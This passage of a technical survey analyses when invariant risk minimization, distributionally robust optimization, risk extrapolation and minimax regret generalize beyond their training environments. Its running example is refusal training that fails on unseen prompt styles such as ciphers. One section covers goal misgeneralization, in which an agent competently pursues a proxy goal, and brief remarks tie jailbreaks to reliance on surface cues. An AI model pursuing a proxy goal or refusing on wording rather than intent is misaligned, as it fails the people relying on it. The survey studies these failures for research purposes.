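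For example, suppose a prompt has two unstable cues, bluntness and profanity, each with independent noise of variance 1. Their strengths (the entries of $\mu_e$) are 2 and 1 in environment A, and 1 and 2 in environment B. Neither cue is stable on its own, but their sum has strength 3 and variance 2 in both environments. The best weight on a Gaussian cue is twice its strength divided by its variance, so the best weight on the sum is 3 in both. The sum therefore passes the test, and IRM will include it because it carries information that the stable features lack and so lowers the training loss. If we add a third environment in which both cues have strength 1, the best weight on the sum there is 2, and no combination of the two cues passes.

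A direction $p$ in the unstable features satisfies the invariance constraint on the training list if $p \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2 \tilde\mu$ in every training environment for some common value $\tilde\mu$. This gives one equation per environment and one unknown per unstable dimension. A solution always exists when there are at least as many unstable dimensions as environments and the means are linearly independent. With more environments than dimensions, the equations generally conflict.

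IRM can fail badly below the threshold. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that some predictor uses only unstable features, satisfies IRM's constraint, and makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where its blend of unstable features is more predictive than the stable ones. The blend is more likely to be more predictive when there are few environments relative to unstable dimensions. In their simulation with three stable and six unstable dimensions, the stable features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the unstable ones 99.8%. With six or fewer environments, IRM performed about like pooled training and failed badly when they reversed the unstable correlations. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor, though training often collapsed to the pooled solution unless they tuned $\lambda$ and the learning rate.

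With 100 dimensions, 10 of them stable, Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold is 91 environments, and the earlier theorem's is about 100. The difference becomes large when the data have many more dimensions than the features behind them. If the same 100 hidden features appear as 10,000 pixels, the earlier theorem requires at least 10,000 environments, while Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold is still 91.

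Nobody knows what $d_e$ would be for prompts. Language, length, politeness, formatting, topic and persona already make six dimensions, and each probably contains many more. If $d_e$ is in the hundreds, twenty languages and formats would be far too few, and IRM could learn any of many combinations of surface cues that happen to be equally reliable across those twenty.

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) proves an identification result for selecting among already measured variables, under conditions that follow the same logic. Leaving out a stable variable must break the invariance, adding an unstable one must make the associations differ between environments, and the unstable variables must not exactly compensate for a missing stable one. The sum of bluntness and profanity violates the second condition as long as the training list contains only A and B.

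### When features are not linear

In linear models, each new environment removes one degree of freedom, until only the stable features are left. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to state a similar condition for nonlinear representations but could not. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the intuition is wrong in the nonlinear case, and prove this by constructing a predictor that looks invariant on the training environments but is not.

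The nonlinear case keeps the same Gaussian features but lets $f$ be any function that preserves the information in them. In the simplified version, all noise variances are 1. The construction places a ball around the mean of the unstable features for each label in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of the samples. Gaussian samples in $d_e$ dimensions mostly lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from their mean, so a radius of $\sqrt{\epsilon\, d_e}$ with $\epsilon$ somewhat above 1 is enough. The representation outputs only the stable features if an input's unstable features fall inside some ball, and all the features otherwise. The classifier on top uses the weights that pooled training would choose.

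Inside the balls, this predictor is identical to the optimal invariant predictor. Outside, it is identical to pooled training. The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\left(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\right)$$

With 90 unstable dimensions and $\epsilon = 2$, $p_\epsilon$ is about 1 in 77,000. The gradient penalty shrinks with the square of $p_\epsilon$, so it is nearly zero. On the rare training inputs that fall outside, the predictor has a lower loss than the invariant one because it uses more information. In high dimensions, the penalized objective will therefore often be lower for this predictor than for the truly invariant one, and telling the two apart would take exponentially many samples.

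Now take a new environment whose mean is at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon} + \delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from every training mean, for some $\delta > 0$. Nearly all of its samples fall outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like pooled training on all but a fraction

$$q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

of them. With 10 training environments and $\delta = 3$, it matches pooled training on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the unstable correlations have also reversed strongly enough, and the pooled classifier was reasonably good in each training environment, its error rate is above $0.975 - q$. This is the situation for which Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM.

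Rosenfeld and colleagues describe such test environments as only moderately different, but in the example above the new mean is about 4.4 noise standard deviations away in each of the 90 dimensions, which is a large shift. The theorem shows that a bad predictor exists and scores well, but not that gradient descent finds it. As Kamath and colleagues observe, the construction needs training environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorize them. A neural network may not learn anything so discontinuous, but the objective does not discourage it. A language model could satisfy an invariance penalty by attending to intent on prompts that resemble the listed formats and relying on surface cues elsewhere. Some jailbreaks fit this pattern, but that is not evidence that this mechanism produces them.

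Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that invariance is guaranteed to extend beyond the training environments only if those environments approximately cover the space of possible environments. Every new environment then resembles a training environment, which leaves the predictor no room to behave differently, but ordinary methods already handle that case. They expect pooled training or distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to do as well as IRM there. DRO minimizes the worst loss over a stated set of distributions, here the training environments.

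In the toy example, suppose the list has five equal-sized environments in which wording matches the right decision 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time. Wording is then right half the time in the pooled data and carries no information, so pooled training follows intent without an invariance penalty. If the 10% environment made up only a small fraction of the data, pooled training could still follow wording, but DRO would not, because it weights environments by their loss rather than their size.

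Covering also requires far more environments than the linear case. If each of 90 unstable features could take just two values, covering all the combinations would take $2^{90}$ environments, or about $10^{27}$, compared with 91 in the linear case.

### When two environments are enough

The covering argument assumes that unlisted environments can differ from the listed ones in any direction. Kamath and colleagues instead study environments that vary only through a parameter $\theta$, where each value of $\theta$ gives a probability distribution over inputs and answers. They ask whether invariance at a few values of $\theta$ implies invariance at all of them. In the toy refusal example, $\theta$ is a single number, the reliability of wording.

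Assuming that environments vary continuously is not enough for invariance on the training list to extend outside it. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous family of environments, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, in which a learner that sees every environment with $\theta$ below 1/4 still has the wrong set of invariant predictors. This happens because the family can change direction after 1/4.

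Suppose each probability is an analytic function of $\theta$, such as a polynomial or an exponential, so that its values on any small interval determine it everywhere. If there are also finitely many possible inputs and answers, then under the exact form of IRM, invariance across almost any two distinct environments extends to the whole family. The proof uses the fact that, for a given representation, the average answer for each feature value is itself an analytic function of $\theta$. If this average changes over the family, it takes any particular value only on a set of measure zero, so it differs between two generic environments. Finitely many inputs allow only finitely many substantively different representations, so almost any two environments work for all of them at once.

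This is consistent with the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues because their features are continuous. With infinitely many representations available, one can always tune a representation to the environments on the list, as with the sum of bluntness and profanity. For infinite spaces, Kamath and colleagues likewise need training environments that fill a region of positive volume, and for the practical, linear form of IRM they need this even when inputs are finite.

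The analytic result helps explain why two environments suffice on Colored MNIST, where training and test environments differ only in the reliability of color. A developer who had A and B at 80% and 90% could expect the same protection at 10%. The result gives no protection when a new kind of attack changes a parameter that was constant across the training list. For example, if all the listed prompts were in plain text, the result does not cover prompts written in cipher.

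### Invariant predictors that still do badly

Kamath and colleagues prove that, in the two-cue problem, any two distinct environments on the training list are enough to determine which predictors are invariant. Even then, IRMv1 can learn a predictor that relies on wording, because its penalty is zero for some predictors that are not invariant.

The earlier arithmetic shows how. Let $a$ be the correlation between intent and the right answer, and $b_e$ the correlation between wording and the right answer in environment $e$. The zero-penalty equation for any environment is

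$$p^2 + q^2 + 2ab_e\,pq = a\,p + b_e\,q$$

If $p = 1/(2a)$, then $2ab_e\,pq = b_e q$, so the terms containing $b_e$, the reliability of wording, cancel and the equation becomes $q^2 = \tfrac12 - 1/(4a^2)$. In the original toy example $a$ is 0.5, which makes the right side negative, so there is no such solution. When $a$ is above about 0.71, meaning that intent is right more than about 85% of the time, a solution exists and satisfies the equation in every environment, however reliable wording is there.

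Kamath and colleagues work through an example where intent is wrong 10% of the time, and wording is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Here $a = 0.8$, so $p = 0.625$ and $q \approx 0.33$. The table lists the losses (half the squared error), including those in a test environment where wording is wrong 90% of the time.

| Environment | Pooled training | Exact IRM | IRM with the linear constraint | Always output zero |
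| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording wrong 20% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Wording wrong 25% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Wording wrong 90% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

The linear version of IRM, which IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows, does worse than pooled training in the test environment. Adding more environments, however many, doesn't change its choice if wording is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. Oddly, the failure appears only when the stable cue is good. In this example, though, all the predictors still make the same yes-or-no decisions, which follow intent, and the harm is misplaced confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 did about as well as pooled training.

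Exact IRM has a different weakness. There may be several invariant predictors, and it selects the one with the lowest training loss. Kamath and colleagues construct an example with two cues, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that take the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$ and are uninformative when they are zero. Both $0.3\,X_1$ and $0.3\,X_2$ are invariant predictors, and no invariant predictor can use both cues. $X_1$ is zero a third of the time in every environment, while $X_2$ is zero with probability $\tfrac13 + 2\theta_e$, which varies by environment. The loss is 0.47 for $0.3\,X_1$ and $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e$ for $0.3\,X_2$. If $\theta_e$ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects $0.3\,X_2$, which becomes useless as $\theta_e$ approaches $1/3$. Refusal training could fail in a similar way if a model relied on users stating their purpose, because a stated purpose might mean the same thing wherever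 it occurs but be missing from most prompts in a new environment.

There are usually several invariant predictors. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), any set of variables that contains all the direct causes of $Y$ and none of its direct or indirect effects is also invariant. So invariance identifies the direct causes only as the smallest invariant set, and even that requires two conditions on the environments. Requiring the joint distribution of features and answers to stay the same would have selected $X_1$ in the example above, but this requirement, like matching feature distributions, fails when the share of harmful requests differs between environments.

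### What other theorems assume

Later work avoids some of these limits by making stronger assumptions. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues study linear classification when the stable features contain all the information the input has about the label. This assumption is plausible for refusal if the user's intent alone determines whether the model should refuse and the prompt usually reveals that intent.

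In their example, the label equals a stable feature $x_{inv}$, which is 0 or 1, and an unstable feature $x_{spu}$ usually agrees with it. The classifier outputs 1 when the score

$$w_{inv}(x_{inv} - \tfrac12) + w_{spu}(x_{spu} - \tfrac12)$$

is at least zero. Any weights with $w_{inv} > |w_{spu}|$ make no errors in any training environment. If the loss counts only wrong decisions, all these classifiers are invariant, and infinitely many environments would not narrow them down. Trouble comes when the unstable feature takes a value that it never had in training. With weights of 1 and 0.5, an input with $x_{inv} = 0$ and $x_{spu} = 5$ gets a score of 1.75 and the wrong label.

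Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, a constraint that favors representations carrying less information about the input. If the unstable feature agrees with the stable one 90% of the time, a representation that keeps only the stable feature carries 1 bit. Adding the unstable feature raises this to about 1.47 bits, so the bottleneck removes that feature. Together, invariance and the bottleneck guarantee generalization whether or not the stable features are fully informative about the label, provided those features take the same range of values in training as in all environments. Ahuja and colleagues prove that without this overlap, no algorithm can guarantee generalization in linear classification, because many decision boundaries fit the training data equally well. The bottleneck also can't separate the two features if they always agree in training, since either one alone then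 carries 1 bit and makes no errors.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) address nonlinear representations and classifiers in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*. They first learn the hidden variables behind the data with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs into a few variables and reconstructs the inputs from them. They then identify which of these variables directly cause the answer and train a classifier on those alone. Hidden variables normally can't be uniquely determined. Lu and colleagues recover them up to simple transformations by assuming that, given the answer and the environment, the variables follow a distribution from the exponential family, a broad class that includes Gaussians.

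They also assume that there are no unobserved common causes and that the process turning hidden variables into observed data is the same in every environment. Otherwise, they say, it would be impossible to infer the hidden variables in a new environment. For prompts, the assumption of a constant process is the hard one to meet. It fails if the way an intent is turned into text changes in a way that no hidden variable captured during training, as it might with a new cipher.

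Other results reduce the number of environments by assuming more about how unstable features vary:

- *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) uses the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which all unstable dimensions share one variance within an environment. It assumes that this variance differs between at least two environments. The difference between their covariance matrices, computed within one class, is then zero in exactly the stable directions, so a single comparison exposes all the unstable ones.
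- *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) uses class averages instead. With $k$ classes, $\lceil d_s/k \rceil + 1$ environments are enough, where $d_s$ is the number of unstable dimensions. For 90 dimensions and 10 classes this is 10 environments, but it needs the averages of the different classes to shift in independent directions.
- *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) needs only a logarithmic number of environments, with its own assumption about how the covariances of unstable features vary. Its test environments are the training environments with the unstable averages flipped, a much narrower set than all environments.
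- *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a family of problems in which two environments suffice even with arbitrarily flexible representations. The input there has to be a perceptual rendering of both the cause and the effects of the answer, and the proof relies on more of the problem's structure than the linear theorems do.

These assumptions are hard to check for text data. The shared-variance assumption, for example, would mean that when bluntness becomes more variable in some environment, politeness, length and formatting all become more variable by the same amount. A developer who could verify this would already know which features were unstable.

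Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, distinguish necessary from sufficient conditions for generalization. They assume that the input determines the answer as well as the causal features do, and that the training environments together show every value of those features. Under these assumptions, a predictor can be optimal in every environment only if it is optimal in every training environment and its representation keeps all the information about the causal features. A predictor that is optimal in every training environment is guaranteed to generalize if one of three other conditions also holds: its representation depends only on the causal features, the training environments together contain every combination of causal and unstable features, or the training data is augmented with every transformation that leaves the causal features unchanged.

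Vuong and colleagues point out that a developer can't verify these guarantees with a limited list of training environments, and that methods that push toward them may break a necessary condition. For example, the information bottleneck favors the smallest representation that works on the training environments, which can discard causal information that only matters elsewhere. When they trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches, raising the strength of the bottleneck from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 44.1%. When photographs were the unseen environment, accuracy hardly changed.

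The requirement to see every combination is a version of the covering argument, and it is hard to meet. Suppose a developer cares about 20 harmful topics, 10 languages and 10 formats. A list of 40 environments can include each of these at least once, but there are 2,000 combinations. If weapons requests appear only in English and drug requests only in French, the data don't determine whether the model should refuse a weapons request in French because of its topic or answer it because of its language.

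## Which unlisted shifts does distributionally robust optimization cover?

A developer who can't count on invariance extending past the training list can instead write down a set of shifts that the model has to withstand, and train against the worst of them. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) does this. Given a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions over inputs and answers, it solves

$$\min_f \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim Q}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

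If training reduces the worst-case loss over $\mathcal{Q}$ to 0.1, then the loss is at most 0.1 on every distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$, apart from estimation error. The guarantee doesn't extend to distributions outside $\mathcal{Q}$, so the shifts it covers depend on how a developer chooses the set. Two common choices are all mixtures of the listed environments and all distributions within some distance of the training distribution.

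### Mixtures of the listed environments

Group DRO minimizes the largest loss among the training environments:

$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(f)$$

Distributionally robust optimization covers mixtures of the listed environments as well as the environments themselves. A mixture draws each request from environment $e$ with probability $\lambda_e$, so its loss is the weighted average $\sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f)$, which can't exceed the largest of the $R^e(f)$. If a model's loss is at most 0.1 on English requests and at most 0.1 on French ones, its loss is at most 0.1 on any blend of English and French traffic, including blends that never occurred in training. But each request in a mixture comes from a single environment, so the guarantee doesn't cover a request that switches from English to French mid-sentence.

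Arjovsky and colleagues prove a result that shows how close group DRO stays to pooled training. They consider a slightly more general objective, which subtracts a baseline $r_e$ from each loss so that one noisy environment doesn't dominate:

$$R^{rob}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \left( R^e(f) - r_e \right)$$

Under mild technical conditions, the minimizer of $R^{rob}$ is a stationary point (a point with zero gradient) of $\sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f)$ for some non-negative weights $\lambda_e$. At the minimum, no small step can lower the loss in all of the worst environments at once, so the gradients of those losses must cancel under some non-negative weights. The baselines are constants with zero gradient, so they affect only the weights.

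When the loss is convex, group DRO is therefore pooled training on a reweighted dataset, and it fails wherever no reweighting would help. In the three-variable example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it, pooled training on a mixture with average noise variance $s$ gives $X_2$ a weight of $s/(s+1)$. The two training environments have variances 10 and 20, so this weight is between 0.91 and 0.95 for every mixture. Group DRO therefore also relies on $X_2$, and its loss can grow without bound in environments that change $X_2$ arbitrarily. Arjovsky and colleagues describe robust learning as interpolating, because it works for noise levels between the two training values, and invariant risk minimization (IRM) as extrapolating, because it works for all noise levels.

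Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, point out that the set of mixtures has at most one direction of variation per environment, however complicated the inputs are. With two training environments, for example, it is a line segment. An advantage of such a small set is that group DRO needs no assumption about the kind of shift, so the right answer for a given input may change between the listed environments, as it does in the toy refusal example.

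### Group DRO on the toy example

Relying on wording gives 80% in A, its worst listed environment, which is still better than the 75% that relying on intent gives in every environment. Group DRO therefore produces a model that relies on wording, as pooled training does, and the model fails in deployment in the same way.

With squared error, group DRO is the same as training on A alone. The wording is less reliable in A, so any sensible predictor that gives it positive weight has a higher loss there, and B never affects the maximum loss. The resulting predictor gives the wording slightly less weight than the pooled predictor does, because the wording cue is weaker in A than on average, but both make the same decisions.

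The result on Colored MNIST is similar. Krueger and colleagues report 88.9% training accuracy and 22.3% test accuracy for group DRO. That test accuracy is only about five points higher than with pooled training.

Group DRO does much better if the list contains an environment where the shortcut fails. Suppose the developer adds the earlier environment C, in which the wording is right only 30% of the time, but C now supplies just 1% of the data. Pooled training still relies on the wording, which is right in about 84% of the pooled data. Group DRO gives the wording no weight, because it in effect trains on a mixture, such as 40% A and 60% C, in which the wording is right half the time and so carries no information.

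The resulting predictor also works in deployment, although no mixture of A, B and C has wording that is right only 10% of the time. So group DRO can succeed outside its guarantee, but it needs a training environment in which the shortcut does worse than the intended rule, which in this example means the wording is right less than 75% of the time. IRM only needs the wording's reliability to differ between training environments.

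### A ball around the training distribution

A developer with only one training environment has no others to mix with it. The usual alternative is to cover every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution $P$. Krueger and colleagues mention two ways to measure that distance. An f-divergence ball contains reweightings of the training data, in which some examples become more common and others rarer. A Wasserstein ball measures how far probability must move between inputs, so it also contains distributions whose inputs differ slightly from those in training. Training an image classifier to withstand small changes to the pixels in its input is an example of the Wasserstein kind.

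Reweighting balls give no help on the toy example, whatever their size. The most common f-divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Going from the pooled data, where the wording is right 85% of the time, to deployment, where it is right 10% of the time, takes a divergence of

$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.85} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.15} \approx 1.40$$

So a ball of radius 1.4 contains the deployment environment. But it also contains a distribution, only $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ away, in which following intent is always wrong. The worst-case error over the ball is about 90% for following the wording and 100% for following intent, so DRO still selects the rule that follows the wording.

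Changing the radius wouldn't reverse the ranking. Reweighting hurts a decision rule most by making the cases it already gets wrong more common, and how common they can become within a given radius depends only on how common they are in training. The rule with fewer training errors therefore never has the larger worst-case error. Many versions of this method also keep the right answer for each input fixed, which excludes the toy example's deployment environment altogether.

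A Wasserstein ball is difficult to define for prompts because it requires choosing a distance between them. If the distance is the number of changed characters, a request in cipher is very far from its plain-text version, while a question about killing a process is close to one about killing a person. Someone could design a distance that puts the cipher close to the plain text, but they would have to think of ciphers first.

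### Extrapolating beyond the list

Krueger and colleagues keep the mixture idea but allow negative weights. Their method, minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), minimizes

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1 \\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}}} \sum_{e} \lambda_e R^e(f) = (1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R^e(f) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_{e} R^e(f)$$

where $m$ is the number of training environments. Setting $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ gives group DRO, and a negative $\lambda_{\min}$ extends the set past the listed environments in the directions in which they differ.

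In the toy example, a weight of 8 on A and $-7$ on B gives an environment where the wording is right $8 \times 80\% - 7 \times 90\% = 10\%$ of the time. This matches the deployment environment exactly, because the three environments differ only in how often the wording is right. Following the wording has an extrapolated error of $8 \times 20\% - 7 \times 10\% = 90\%$, compared with 25% for following intent. Intent is the better choice for any $\lambda_{\min}$ below $-0.5$. The extended set also contains a fictitious environment where the wording is right 160% of the time. Krueger and colleagues accept such cases, which they call quasiprobability distributions.

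In practice they prefer a simpler objective, variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), which they found more stable and effective:

$$\beta \operatorname{Var}\left(\{R^1(f), \ldots, R^m(f)\}\right) + \sum_{e} R^e(f)$$

The V-REx penalty is zero when the model has the same loss in every training environment. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives pooled training, and a very large $\beta$ forces the losses to be equal. For a language model, the losses would be those in different prompt contexts. *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) points out that V-REx does not follow from the extrapolation argument. V-REx is still related to MM-REx, since with two environments MM-REx penalizes the gap between the losses and V-REx penalizes the square of the gap. But V-REx doesn't specify a set of distributions, so a given $\beta$ doesn't come with a worst-case guarantee.

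The following table shows the results of applying these objectives to the toy example. The loss is half the squared error, and the variance is the average squared deviation from the mean.

| Objective | Weight on intent | Weight on wording | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in deployment | Deployment accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 10% |
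| Group DRO | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 10% |
| V-REx, $\beta = 100$ | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 75% |
| V-REx, very large $\beta$ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 75% |

As $\beta$ grows, the weight on the wording shrinks gradually, and the decisions switch to intent at $\beta = 62.5$. In the example where Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 fails, V-REx with a very large penalty also removes the weight on the wording that IRMv1 leaves in place. The gap between the losses in A and B is proportional to $q(1 - ap)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the weights on intent and wording and $a$ is the correlation between intent and the right answer. The losses are therefore equal only if $q = 0$ or $p = 1/a$, and the best predictor with $q = 0$ always has the lower loss.

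Krueger and colleagues' main stated assumption is that shifts at deployment may be larger than those in training but must be of the same kinds. For example, no weighted combination of English environments produces a French one, even if some weights are negative.

Krueger and colleagues prove that for a linear system, equal losses identify the causes of $Y$ if the environments include three different interventions on each variable. With 100 variables, that is 300 environments. Wrong coefficients can give equal losses only if the value that each intervention sets solves a quadratic equation. The equation has at most two solutions, so a third intervention rules them out. The proof also assumes that the learner observes all of the causes and that $Y$ is equally hard to predict in every environment.

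The last assumption matters because V-REx can't distinguish a poorly fitted environment from an inherently noisy one. In the three-variable example, the pooled predictor's errors of 0.92 and 0.96 are both lower and more equal than the causal rule's 10 and 20, so V-REx selects the pooled predictor for every $\beta$. Krueger and colleagues also found in simulations that V-REx performs poorly when noise differs across environments. In safety training, one language could have a higher loss only because its requests are more ambiguous or its judge is less accurate. V-REx might then equalize the losses by making the model worse in the other languages.

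On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 71.5% accuracy in training and 68.7% in test, about two points above IRMv1's test accuracy. Krueger and colleagues reused Arjovsky and colleagues' settings and acknowledge that some of these results relied on tuning to the test environment, which a developer can't do for shifts that haven't happened. They also built harder versions that vary the mix of classes, digits or shades between the training environments. With strong imbalances, none of 340 random settings of IRMv1 beat chance, while V-REx beat it in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials on the three versions. On four standard image benchmarks, V-REx's accuracy was within a point of pooled training's.

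### Large networks fit every group

The equivalence with reweighting also causes problems inside the listed environments. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that simply applying group DRO to very large networks fails. Such a network can fit its training data perfectly, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves group DRO nothing to improve. The poor results on some groups appear only on new examples.

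Their remedy was to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalizing large weights unusually strongly or by ending training early. With either method, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on a language task (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. Strong regularization was important for worst-group accuracy even where it wasn't needed for average accuracy.

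These gains are for groups defined in advance. Regularization doesn't address the separate problem of shifts outside the listed groups, which later results with minimax objectives concern, including Krueger and colleagues' 22.3% for group DRO on Colored MNIST. Both problems probably apply to refusal training, since a large language model can easily fit a few thousand labeled requests in every listed language.

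### Minimax regret

Another problem with worst-case loss is that if every predictor has high loss in one environment, that environment determines the maximum, and improving elsewhere doesn't lower the training objective. Regret avoids this by measuring how far the loss in each environment exceeds the lowest loss achievable there. This amounts to setting each baseline $r_e$ in $R^{rob}$ to that lowest loss.

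*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies this to goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning, where an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the paper's main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, because it leads to much the same behavior as the true goal in most of training. Each maze layout is a level. In a distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy goal optimally and still do badly on the true goal.

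Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward. Suppose the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1 and only 0.5% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy goal loses at most 0.005 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can produce such an agent. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and the agent loses more than 0.5 in each, it loses more than 0.45 on average. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

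The second theorem covers minimax regret training, which minimizes the largest expected regret over all distributions of levels. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward under every distribution over the specified levels. This holds because the agent sees which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every level, and an agent within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every distribution over the levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum.

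The guarantee holds only if the deployment levels are among the specified ones and the reward is correct in the rare levels that distinguish the goals. The second condition is hard to meet when a fallible judge supplies the reward, because an adversary searching for high regret could end up selecting the prompts on which the judge is wrong.

The guarantee also weakens when the learner can't tell which environment it is in, as in the toy refusal example. The table lists each rule's regret in that example, which is how many percentage points its error exceeds that of the best rule for the environment.

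| Rule | A | B | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the wording | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Follow the intent | 5 | 15 | 15 |

When the specified set contains only A and B, minimax regret follows the wording, as group DRO does. When the set includes the deployment environment, minimax regret follows intent. The same prompt calls for opposite decisions in B and the deployment environment, so no rule has zero regret in both, and the lowest worst-case regret any rule can achieve is 15 points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by adding the unavoidable regret to the bound. If a deployment consists only of B, the bound then guarantees, at best, a result within 15 points of optimal.

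Their experiments use three small grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third has keys and chests. Its training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and its test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that has learned to hoard keys wastes time. They varied the share of distinguishing training levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried none.

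Agents trained in the ordinary way on randomly generated levels pursued the proxy goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the true goal in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. The regret-based methods keep a collection of high-regret levels and train on them repeatedly. In the corner world, agents trained with any of these methods learned the true goal with 1% distinguishing levels, and some methods needed far fewer. The strongest version also edited levels to make new ones and calculated the best possible reward exactly. Its agents learned the true goal in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

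When the editing method estimated regret more realistically, from the best reward the agent had obtained so far in a level, it did worse than ordinary training in the key world. The agent rarely earned a high reward by chance in distinguishing levels, so the method underestimated the agent's regret there and neglected those levels.

The results for a zero share, where the original training levels included no distinguishing levels, are the most relevant to unlisted shifts. The standard edits moved walls and the mouse but never moved the cheese from its usual place, so they could not produce a distinguishing level. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, the method prevented misgeneralization. With this approach, a developer no longer has to list the environments but does have to write a generator that can produce them. For example, a prompt generator that only paraphrases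 English requests will never produce a cipher.

### Robust preference optimization

DRO also applies to training on human preferences. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, let $h_\pi(x, y_w, y_l)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The standard loss averages $-\log \sigma(\tau h_\pi)$ over all pairs, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ is a constant. Ramesh and colleagues replace the average over everyone with the worst group:

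$$\min_\pi \max_{g} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x_g, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}_g}\left[-\log \sigma(\tau h_\pi(x_g, y_w, y_l))\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the data from group $g$, and $x_g$ is the prompt with the group's name or description added. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm with the same abbreviation.) Their algorithm alternates between multiplying a group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss and updating the model with the weighted gradient, so groups with high accumulated losses get more weight. For models in which only the last layer changes, they prove that the error after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

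"Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF" defines the set of distributions as all mixtures of the groups. In its main experiment, the groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 survey questions each on topics such as politics, religion and technology. For each question, the preferred answer was the most popular one in that country, and the rejected answer was a randomly chosen alternative. Training Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, with a squared-loss variant of the method lowered the worst group's loss, raised that group's accuracy and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups, compared with the non-robust version.

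The experiment trained and evaluated on the same five countries, so it did not test the method on an unseen group. The guarantee covers a user base with any mix of Nigerian, Egyptian, Indian, Chinese and Japanese preferences, but not a sixth country, whose name would not have appeared in the fine-tuning prompts. Ramesh and colleagues note that even for listed groups, the method has no significant advantage over ordinary preference training when the groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that optimizing for the worst group may lower average performance.

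## How many environments are enough if they are drawn at random?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gives no guarantee about shifts outside the set a developer specifies, because nothing connects that set to other environments. Random sampling can provide that connection. If the training environments are a random sample from a larger population, the developer can learn something about the environments the sample missed, just as a pollster who questions a thousand randomly chosen voters learns something about millions of others.

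### Environments as a random sample

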